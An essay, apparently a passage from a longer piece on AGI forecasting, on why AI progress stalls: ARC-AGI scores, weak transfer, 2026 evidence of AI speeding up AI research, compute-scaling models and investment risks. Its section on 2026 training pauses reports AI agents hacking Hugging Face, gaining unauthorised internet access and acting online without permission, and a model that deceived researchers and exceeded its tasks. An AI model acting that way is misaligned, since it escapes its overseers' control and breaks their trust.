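In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test whether a system could work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the system has to apply the rule to a new grid. Most people find most of the puzzles fairly easy. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, GPT-3 solved 0% of them in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024, although language models improved greatly at almost everything else in those four years.

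The stall was confined to one method, language models, as well as one domain. In a 2020 competition, a hand-built program that searched through combinations of grid operations solved about 20% of the tasks. Language models caught up with it only in September 2024, with an early version of o1. In December, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's computing budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Extending the trend in language models' scores from 2020 to 2024, before o1, would have put 75% at about 2080.

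Some of that jump was specific to the test. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 partly on the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. But by 2026 the best models solved about 98%.

The stall itself did not delay transformative AI, which does not depend on solving coloured-grid puzzles, but the weakness behind it may have mattered more. Training models to reason at length before answering also brought large gains in mathematics and programming, which suggests that the puzzles had exposed the lack of a more widely useful ability.

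A sceptic's essay, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, made a similar argument using the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. It said that a chart of GPT models' scores would be mostly a flat line, and that AI was not reliably improving on the kinds of task that frontier models struggle with. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored more than 50% on the test in December 2025.

Stalled domains start to improve partly because people start working on them. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay on the newsletter Interconnects, argues that researchers solve domains when they focus on them, and that improvement in one domain doesn't reliably spread to others. If so, a flat line is weak evidence that a domain is hard when nobody has seriously tried to improve it, and much stronger evidence when it persists through years of well-funded effort.

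### Learning from few examples

In 2023, Cotra and Erdil identified a more general weakness. Language models needed many more examples than people to learn something new, and they were worse at transfer, or applying what they had learned in one domain to a very different one. Cotra pointed out that human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah yet can build rockets and run companies. She thought models had nothing like this range, although they were transferring their skills further as they got larger.

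She was also unimpressed by early claims that GPT-3 could learn from a few examples in its instructions. Given some English sentences with French translations, it would translate the next one, but it already knew both languages, so it had learned only which task to do. GPT-4 was better, and could pick up the rules of an unfamiliar party game. Even so, Erdil mentioned reports that it could not play tic-tac-toe properly, and he expected other strange gaps to appear when people tried to use AI throughout the economy.

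One test proposed in the dialogue was to train a system on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, then show it a first-person shooter for the first time. Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards Kokotajlo's earlier dates if, by 2025, such a system became decent at the shooter after about an hour of play.

The nearest public equivalent is ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026. It puts a system into small games without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The best AI score at release was below 1%. In September ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard set-up. A gain this large in six months should make forecasters less confident that the weakness will last. But the games are much simpler than a commercial shooter, and outsiders don't know how many similar games the model had practised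 on. Cotra gave Narayanan the same reason for the lack of good transfer tests, since nobody can measure how far a test is from the training data without knowing what was in that data.

Researchers have made progress partly by working around the problem. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT briefly retrained a small language model on each ARC puzzle's own examples before it answered, and it solved 53% of a public set. Cotra had suggested a simpler workaround, in which a model reasons aloud about what to learn from its experience and stores the lessons in notes to consult later. Neither workaround requires a model to learn as efficiently as a person, though either may be enough for a particular job.

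In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin finds that models still struggle with messy, complex real-world tasks. He reviews attempts to measure how well they do such work, including simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

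### Whether AI research needs transfer

Cotra did not think weak transfer would prevent transformative AI. She argued that developers could train a system directly on machine-learning engineering, so it would not need to learn the job from a few examples. It would already know a great deal about human disciplines from its training text. AI companies could also use it before it was polished enough to sell. Even if it were clumsy outside its speciality, it might speed up AI research, which could then produce better systems.

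This argument is stronger if most AI research resembles programming, as the essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes. The essay describes the work as finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, and says that much of this reduces to software engineering.

Erdil agreed that AI would help researchers but expected important parts of the job to remain for humans. He thought systems might lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code that ran too slowly, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. He saw a substantial chance that such weaknesses would persist, which would stop AI from fully automating AI research or greatly speeding up progress in semiconductors.

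His timetable was too slow for at least one ability. He suggested in 2023 that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. This weakens his dates more than his argument that systems could be excellent at some things while lacking competence at others.

Both of them could be right about the next few years, because a system can double the speed of research without being able to do all of it. They disagree about whether the faster research would then remove the remaining gaps. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports Erdil's view. It extends Narayanan's argument about learning from real tasks by treating slow, expensive interaction with the real world as the only source of problems to learn from. If so, a system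 that spent all its time in a data centre might become superb at AI research but remain mediocre at running a hospital. Narayanan said in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Most of the evidence on this dispute comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat from January to July. He also estimated, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

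OpenAI's next set of figures showed more improvement. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success roughly tripled in both cases. If Naam read the earlier results correctly, and the two sets of figures measure the same thing, most of the improvement must have come after July, which would make the flat period a temporary stall of about half a year.

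These are self-reported estimates, and they vary greatly between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The last figure counts against the expectation that AI research will be easy to automate because it is mostly software engineering. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives averages for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

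The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved, so the success rates do not depend on the models alone. It also reports that agent work per researcher grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays each day, while progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI ran at 16.4 points a year, against the 14 that Epoch AI measures across the field. Eleven times as much agent work therefore accompanied progress that was perhaps 17% faster than across the field. Something other than agent work may be the bottleneck, or research done in October may take months to affect a finished model.

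Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compared the companies' internal data with forecasts of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Extrapolating METR's benchmark results using ECI scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam's central estimates from real tasks were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon was 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

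The gap is large enough to count against forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as measures of ordinary research, but it probably exaggerates the models' weakness. Some real assignments are badly specified or impossible. If these made up 20% of assignments at every length, even a perfect system could succeed only 80% of the time, and a model that made occasional mistakes would have no 80% horizon. A 50% horizon is less sensitive to this problem, and OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours.

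Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. METR's staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would not rule out any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

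The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Growth in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

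Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that those using its best internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. But the two numbers need not conflict. Under Amdahl's law, if AI made half the research process 12 times faster and did nothing for the other half, the whole process would run only about 1.8 times faster.

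On balance, the 2026 evidence favours Cotra's claim that AI can speed up AI research before it matches people at transfer. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's official *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious, calling it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

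Erdil's claim about full automation has not failed yet. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's findings by saying that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could accelerate further. According to ixbt.com, OpenAI researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and consider themselves better than AI at choosing what to investigate.

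Research taste is therefore where a local stall is most likely to delay forecasts that depend on automated research. If choosing ideas and judging results took up 20% of a project and AI never improved at them, the project could not run more than five times faster unless cheap experiments made up for the poor choices. An OpenAI pretraining researcher said he still had a better sense than AI of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last long.

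## Stalls caused by scarce inputs and by deliberate pauses

AI progress can slow because developers run short of something they need or choose to pause. Shortages of money, chips and electricity slow AI mainly by slowing the growth of compute, the computing power that developers use to train models and test ideas. A shortage of data instead makes extra compute less useful.

### From compute to the time horizon

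Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor, A, for the quality of the algorithms. A doubles when a better algorithm achieves the same result with half the training compute.

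Researchers raise A by running experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute for experiments and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E stays fixed, this rate falls as A rises, which represents ideas getting harder to find. Algorithms can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if developers keep adding compute for experiments. The rate then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

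A compute slowdown therefore hurts progress twice, because developers have less to train with and less to experiment with. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, the model reduces to one line:

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, each doubling of research compute makes the horizon about 1.85 times as long, and almost half of the gain comes through experiments. Whatever the values, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

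This proportionality holds only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. Correcting for an inefficient balance between model size and training data raised this to 95%.

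The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. It comes from only two families, many of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the line flattens slightly at the top. The flattening matters because, when the researchers let γ fall as compute grows, a slowdown delayed the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

For the forecast, they estimated OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its non-profit tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They converted dollars into arithmetic operations by estimating which chips OpenAI used, what the chips cost and how fully it used them. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys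 would keep growing at its historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

As a result, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed.

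Whitfill and colleagues say that their model applies only until a "software-only singularity" begins, in which AI systems improve their own software explosively without needing much more compute. If a large workforce of automated researchers could do that, the horizon might rise sharply even if the chip supply stopped growing. When they added human researchers to the model as a second input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45%, close to the 50% in the simpler model.

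But that calculation used a staff growing 1.6-fold a year. If AI agents can replace researchers, labour is now growing much faster. OpenAI progressed only slightly faster than the field while its agent work rose elevenfold, as one would expect if compute were the main constraint. However, METR credited AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration.

### The forecast against 2026 figures

The paper's seven-month doubling time is too long for recent models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

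METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings away. The best models would reach it in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every seven. Compute growth would hardly have slowed by then, so most of the projected four-year delay to this milestone would not occur.

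The slowdown could still delay more demanding milestones. Going from Naam's 12-minute estimate for OpenAI's real research tasks at 80% reliability to a month takes almost ten doublings, or more than three years at four months per doubling.

The acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, shortening the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four requires compute to double 1.75 times as often. Training compute had been growing at least fourfold a year, so it would have to grow at least elevenfold a year.

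Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, don't show anything like that. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. Even if each dollar bought 1.5 times as much compute, that is less than a sixfold increase in compute, some of which was used to serve customers. One company's accounts aren't conclusive, but they suggest that something else contributed to the acceleration, such as better training for reasoning or AI's help with research.

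OpenAI's projection is harder to check, because the company has postponed its own listing until 2027 and has not yet published a prospectus. Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter that four other companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. This is consistent with the projection, in which compute growth also stays close to its old rate until about 2028.

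### The compute overhang

A compute overhang exists when developers could use far more compute simply by spending more. In the 2023 dialogue by Habryka and colleagues, Cotra said that companies had been training AI on "chump change" and were starting to spend serious sums. They could increase spending quickly for a few years by buying a larger share of the chips that existing factories could make. After that, growth would slow because they would need more data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines.

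Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. She gave a 25% chance that by then AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI was more likely than not to arrive before the overhang ran out. In Erdil's median scenario, developers would scale up for another five to ten years, to training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations, before supply limits slowed them. He expected software progress to slow along with compute, as it does in the later model by Whitfill and colleagues.

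An overhang concentrates some of a forecast's probability in the early years and spreads the rest over a long tail. Suppose a forecaster does not know how many more tenfold increases in effective compute it will take to reach transformative AI. She gives each of the next ten increases an 8% chance of being the one that gets there, and a 20% chance that ten will not be enough. Each increase takes one year until the overhang runs out at the end of year 4. Later increases take four years each.

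| End of year | Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Chance if compute kept growing tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 32% |
| 7 | 38% | 56% |
| 10 | 44% | 80% |
| 28 | 80% | At least 80% |

The chance of arrival drops from 8% to 2% a year when the overhang ends, although the forecaster has learned nothing discouraging about AI. Her median is 13 years, compared with a little over six if growth had continued. The median is also very sensitive to small changes in her assumptions. If algorithms became ten times more efficient overnight, it would fall to nine years. Habryka noticed the same sensitivity in Cotra's forecast and suggested that it exaggerated her disagreement with Kokotajlo.

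Erdil's forecast had a much longer tail, with a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. The long tail reflects his doubt that scaling would be enough at all. Limits on chip supply cannot explain waits of that length.

By 2026 the overhang had not obviously run out. Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of the year was less than $9 billion, so it is very unlikely to have spent tens of billions on one training run. Its spending can therefore still rise before reaching the level Cotra had in mind, if suppliers can deliver the chips.

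### How long each shortage might last

Compute growth may slow before any input runs out, because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase at once, and would rather fund a tenfold increase and look at the returns before deciding on the next. The lead time for each step, from planning a model to deploying it, is also longer than when developers could rent a small amount of compute. If a tenfold increase takes one year, compute grows tenfold a year, but if it takes two or three years, annual growth falls to 3.2-fold or 2.2-fold.

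With chips, these delays add up. Nvidia has announced a large system for 2027, but in a forum comment in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects customers to complete only a fraction of the build-out in 2028 and most of it in 2029. Such a wait can cause a local stall. In his account, companies without large-scale access to Google's own chips, such as OpenAI, would have to wait for the Nvidia system to serve models of a size that Google and Anthropic could already offer in 2026–2027. A shortage of factories lasts longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and did not start volume production there until late 2024.

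Electricity can take as long or longer to secure. American power projects completed in 2023 typically took about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. But data centre developers can sometimes avoid the wait, as xAI did in 2024 by installing gas turbines next to its data centre in Memphis. A power shortage is therefore more likely to raise costs and slow growth for a few years than to stop it.

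A shortage of data, by contrast, would not end after a predictable construction time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Companies cannot get people to write several times as much text by paying them. The shortage would end when developers learned to get more from existing text or to train on something else, such as problems whose answers a computer can check. It therefore resembles a stall that begins when a method is exhausted, and it could last for months or decades.

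### Investment feedback

A shortage of money is the least predictable of these, because it depends on what investors think of AI's progress. If models disappoint them, they may refuse to fund the next increase in compute, which would slow progress further and seem to confirm their doubts.

The model by Whitfill and colleagues illustrates how strong this effect could be. Suppose research compute has been growing fourfold a year while the horizon doubles every seven months. If investors allow only twofold growth, the horizon doubles every 14 months. If spending stays flat and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the horizon doubles about every two years. If spending falls by a third each year, the cuts offset the gains from cheaper compute and the horizon stops growing.

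Lead times make recovery slower. Researchers might find a successor method six months into a stall, but the chips they need to scale it up could be two years away because nobody ordered them. Lack of investment would then prolong a technical stall that would otherwise have been short.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AI progress could stall but probably won't. He has warned that an unforeseen difficulty without a quick solution could cause a financial crash, because people investing trillions expect progress to continue at its current pace. A forecaster who agrees with him should give a stall a modest probability but allow for it to last longer than the technical problem that caused it.

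Chips that companies have already bought could weaken the feedback, because they would still work after a crash and researchers might be able to rent them cheaply. A company with enough revenue can also pay for compute without raising money from investors. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% a year later, after revenue had grown from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 the company made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion.

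Long contracts would keep some spending going, but they also make a serious disappointment more dangerous. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, an average of more than $50 billion a year. Anthropic cannot cancel many parts of these agreements, or must pay even if it doesn't use the compute. If a stall froze revenue at its second-quarter rate, about $46 billion a year, the contracts could absorb all of it. Some of the partners are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, so a crisis at one company could quickly spread to others.

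Technology shares fell worldwide in October 2026 as investors worried about debt, borrowing costs and whether data centres would earn enough, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but by mid-November it was raising money at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

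Yet investors kept funding AI companies. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in new equity, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November. The sell-off shows that confidence can fall quickly even when capability has not stalled. It does not show what investors would do if models stopped improving, because in 2026 models were still improving fast and revenue was growing with them. The feedback remains plausible, but nobody has observed it at today's scale of spending.

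### The pauses of 2026

A company can also choose to pause training even when it has the money, chips and ideas to continue. OpenAI did this after agents in one of its security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

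OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models. Both resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October and said it had barred internet access.

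In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI never released the model, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers got a new version about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on the intended October date.

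Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning in the summer, after agents in its testing environments took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic said the pause covered its higher-risk training environments and lasted several weeks.

A longer delay is still in force. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no security incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and better alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI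 model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also suspended the general release of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. A company could in principle describe a disappointing training run as a safety pause, but Anthropic would have had easier ways to hide a technical failure. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also warned investors there that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long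 AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports.

### What a pause reveals about technical limits

A pause gives little evidence about whether the methods still work, because the developer stops before finding out what more training would achieve. There was some evidence that OpenAI's methods still worked, as Gangwar reports that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. Somebody who looked only at OpenAI's public releases would have seen no progress in October, and might have blamed a technical limit when the cause was a decision about safety.

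The pauses were also too short to show up clearly in a long trend. If the horizon normally doubles every four months, stopping all progress for six weeks would leave it about 21% shorter than it would otherwise have been. Stopping for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's pause, would leave it about 6% shorter. These figures are probably too high, because other work can continue while one stage of training is paused. Anthropic, for example, released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, in the month it had planned to start pretraining its next model.

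Competition limits how long one company will wait. Amodei called a six-week wait "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A law binding every company could make them wait much longer.

Unlike a single pause, a delay that recurs with every new model would lower the rate of progress itself. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. The slowdown might still be modest, because researchers could use the previous model during the wait.

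The GPT-6.1 Astra case offers some evidence of a technical limit, though on control rather than capability. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". If developers kept building more capable models but could not get them to follow instructions, releases could stall for years even as capability grew inside the companies. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, which suggests it had not reached that point.

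## How to tell a real stall from an apparent one

The best score on a measure may stop rising because developers have run out of ways to improve their models, because they haven't released their better models, or because the measure doesn't capture the improvement. The best score on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark measure, stayed flat for a time after March 2023, and any of these could be the reason.

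### The flat year after GPT-4

In Epoch AI's table, scores rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3.3 points a year. Six months later, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3, a pace of about 25 points a year.

Epoch found that two straight lines meeting in April 2024 fit the record score better than a single line, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. In the fifteen months after GPT-4, the record score rose at about 40% of the earlier rate. The slowdown came entirely in the first year. Until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, the record score rose by only 0.8 points, about a tenth of what the earlier rate implied.

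Other developers improved much faster than the record did. Meta's best open model went from 113.6 points in July 2023 to 127.7 a year later, and Anthropic's best model went from 119.2 to 130.0 in eleven months. They were catching up with GPT-4, which had arrived early. GPT-4 came out about three points, or half a year of progress, above the trend line that Epoch later fitted to models that don't reason at length before answering. Claude 3 Opus was almost three points below that line.

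Because OpenAI was so far ahead, the record could rise only when it beat its own model or a rival caught up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI spent part of 2023 on GPT-4 Turbo, which was much cheaper to use but scored about the same. It presumably began work on o1 well before releasing a preview in September 2024, so some of the research behind the later jump probably happened while the record was flat.

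The scores are too imprecise to rule out measurement error as the cause of the apparent stall. Epoch's confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, more than four times as wide as the rise in the record score from GPT-4 to June 2024. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scored 121.9, almost four points below the original. If that lower score were right for both versions, the record would have grown by about 6.4 points a year, only a mild slowdown.

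A wrong date can distort an estimate of the growth rate. Epoch's earlier table lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024. The later edition lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the earlier entry probably combined the May date with a later version's score. Using that entry as listed would raise estimated growth after GPT-4 to 5.5 points a year.

METR's time horizon offers a partly independent check. In METR's original figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and the leading models of the next 13 months all fell between 5 and 9 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 19 minutes. The horizon had therefore doubled 1.8 times in fifteen months, compared with 2.2 times if it had doubled every seven months. Both measures show the same flat year, so an error in the index is unlikely to explain all of it. The most likely explanation is a gap in frontier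 releases, during which the ability to build such models spread from one company to several. Outsiders cannot tell from the scores whether OpenAI was also stuck for part of that time.

### The "wall" reports of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman responded on social media that "there is no wall". Steve Newman's essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written soon afterwards, states the claim of a slowdown more carefully: enlarging models and their training data had driven progress from 2018 to 2023, and the gains from doing so were now running out.

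Before these reports appeared, the best ECI score had risen from 130.0 in June to 136.6 in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model. The full o1 added another six points in December. The index was therefore rising faster than it ever had when people said progress had stalled. The reports were about pretraining larger models on more data, but the gains came from reasoning models.

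OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.6, which was 11.4 points above GPT-4 but five points below o1, released two months earlier. That would have disappointed anyone who expected the largest model to be the best. But GPT-4.5 was about two points above Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models, which was fitted partly to GPT-4.5's own score. Non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year, while reasoning models had gained 14 a year since September 2024. The reports were right that pretraining was no longer the fastest way to improve models, but "wall" was too strong a word because pretraining was still improving them at its old rate.

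Reasoning models soon led to exaggerated expectations too. Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 went well beyond expectations, and that the eventual release was slower and underwhelming by comparison. Even so, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, more than four points above o1.

Nobody can use the ECI to repeat this comparison for later years, because Epoch treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. If pretraining had stopped contributing in mid-2025 and reinforcement learning had made up the difference, the ECI would not show it.

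### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* describes the launch as disappointing, with marginal benchmark gains over the previous model and many users complaining that GPT-5 was worse to talk to. The launch revived the fear that AI progress had stalled.

On the ECI, GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. It scored 150.0, and Epoch's fitted line for that date is at 150.07. Epoch fitted that line partly to later models, but extending a straight line from o1-mini to o3-pro, the record holder in June 2025, would have given a forecast of 149.8 for August.

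The time horizon gave a similar result. METR put GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes, up from about 1 hour 31 minutes for o3 less than four months earlier, a doubling time of a little over six months. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 nearly five months sooner than GPT-4 had followed GPT-3, so the doubling time was slightly over six months in both cases.

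Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from comparing it with recent models rather than with GPT-4. It was 24 points ahead of GPT-4 but only 2.5 ahead of o3-pro, which was two months old. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, GPT-5 would have looked like a huge advance. People who had expected progress to speed up sharply did have reason to reconsider, as Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) did. But the lack of a sharp speedup is not evidence that progress stalled.

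Landymore writes that Google's Gemini 3 restored some faith in the AI industry in November, and that the remaining doubts shifted to whether OpenAI could still lead the industry. Gemini 3 Pro was about a point below trend on the ECI, so by that measure it was an odd reason for relief. OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2 Pro. By June 2026 the highest ECI score was 162.5.

### Full marks and changing tests

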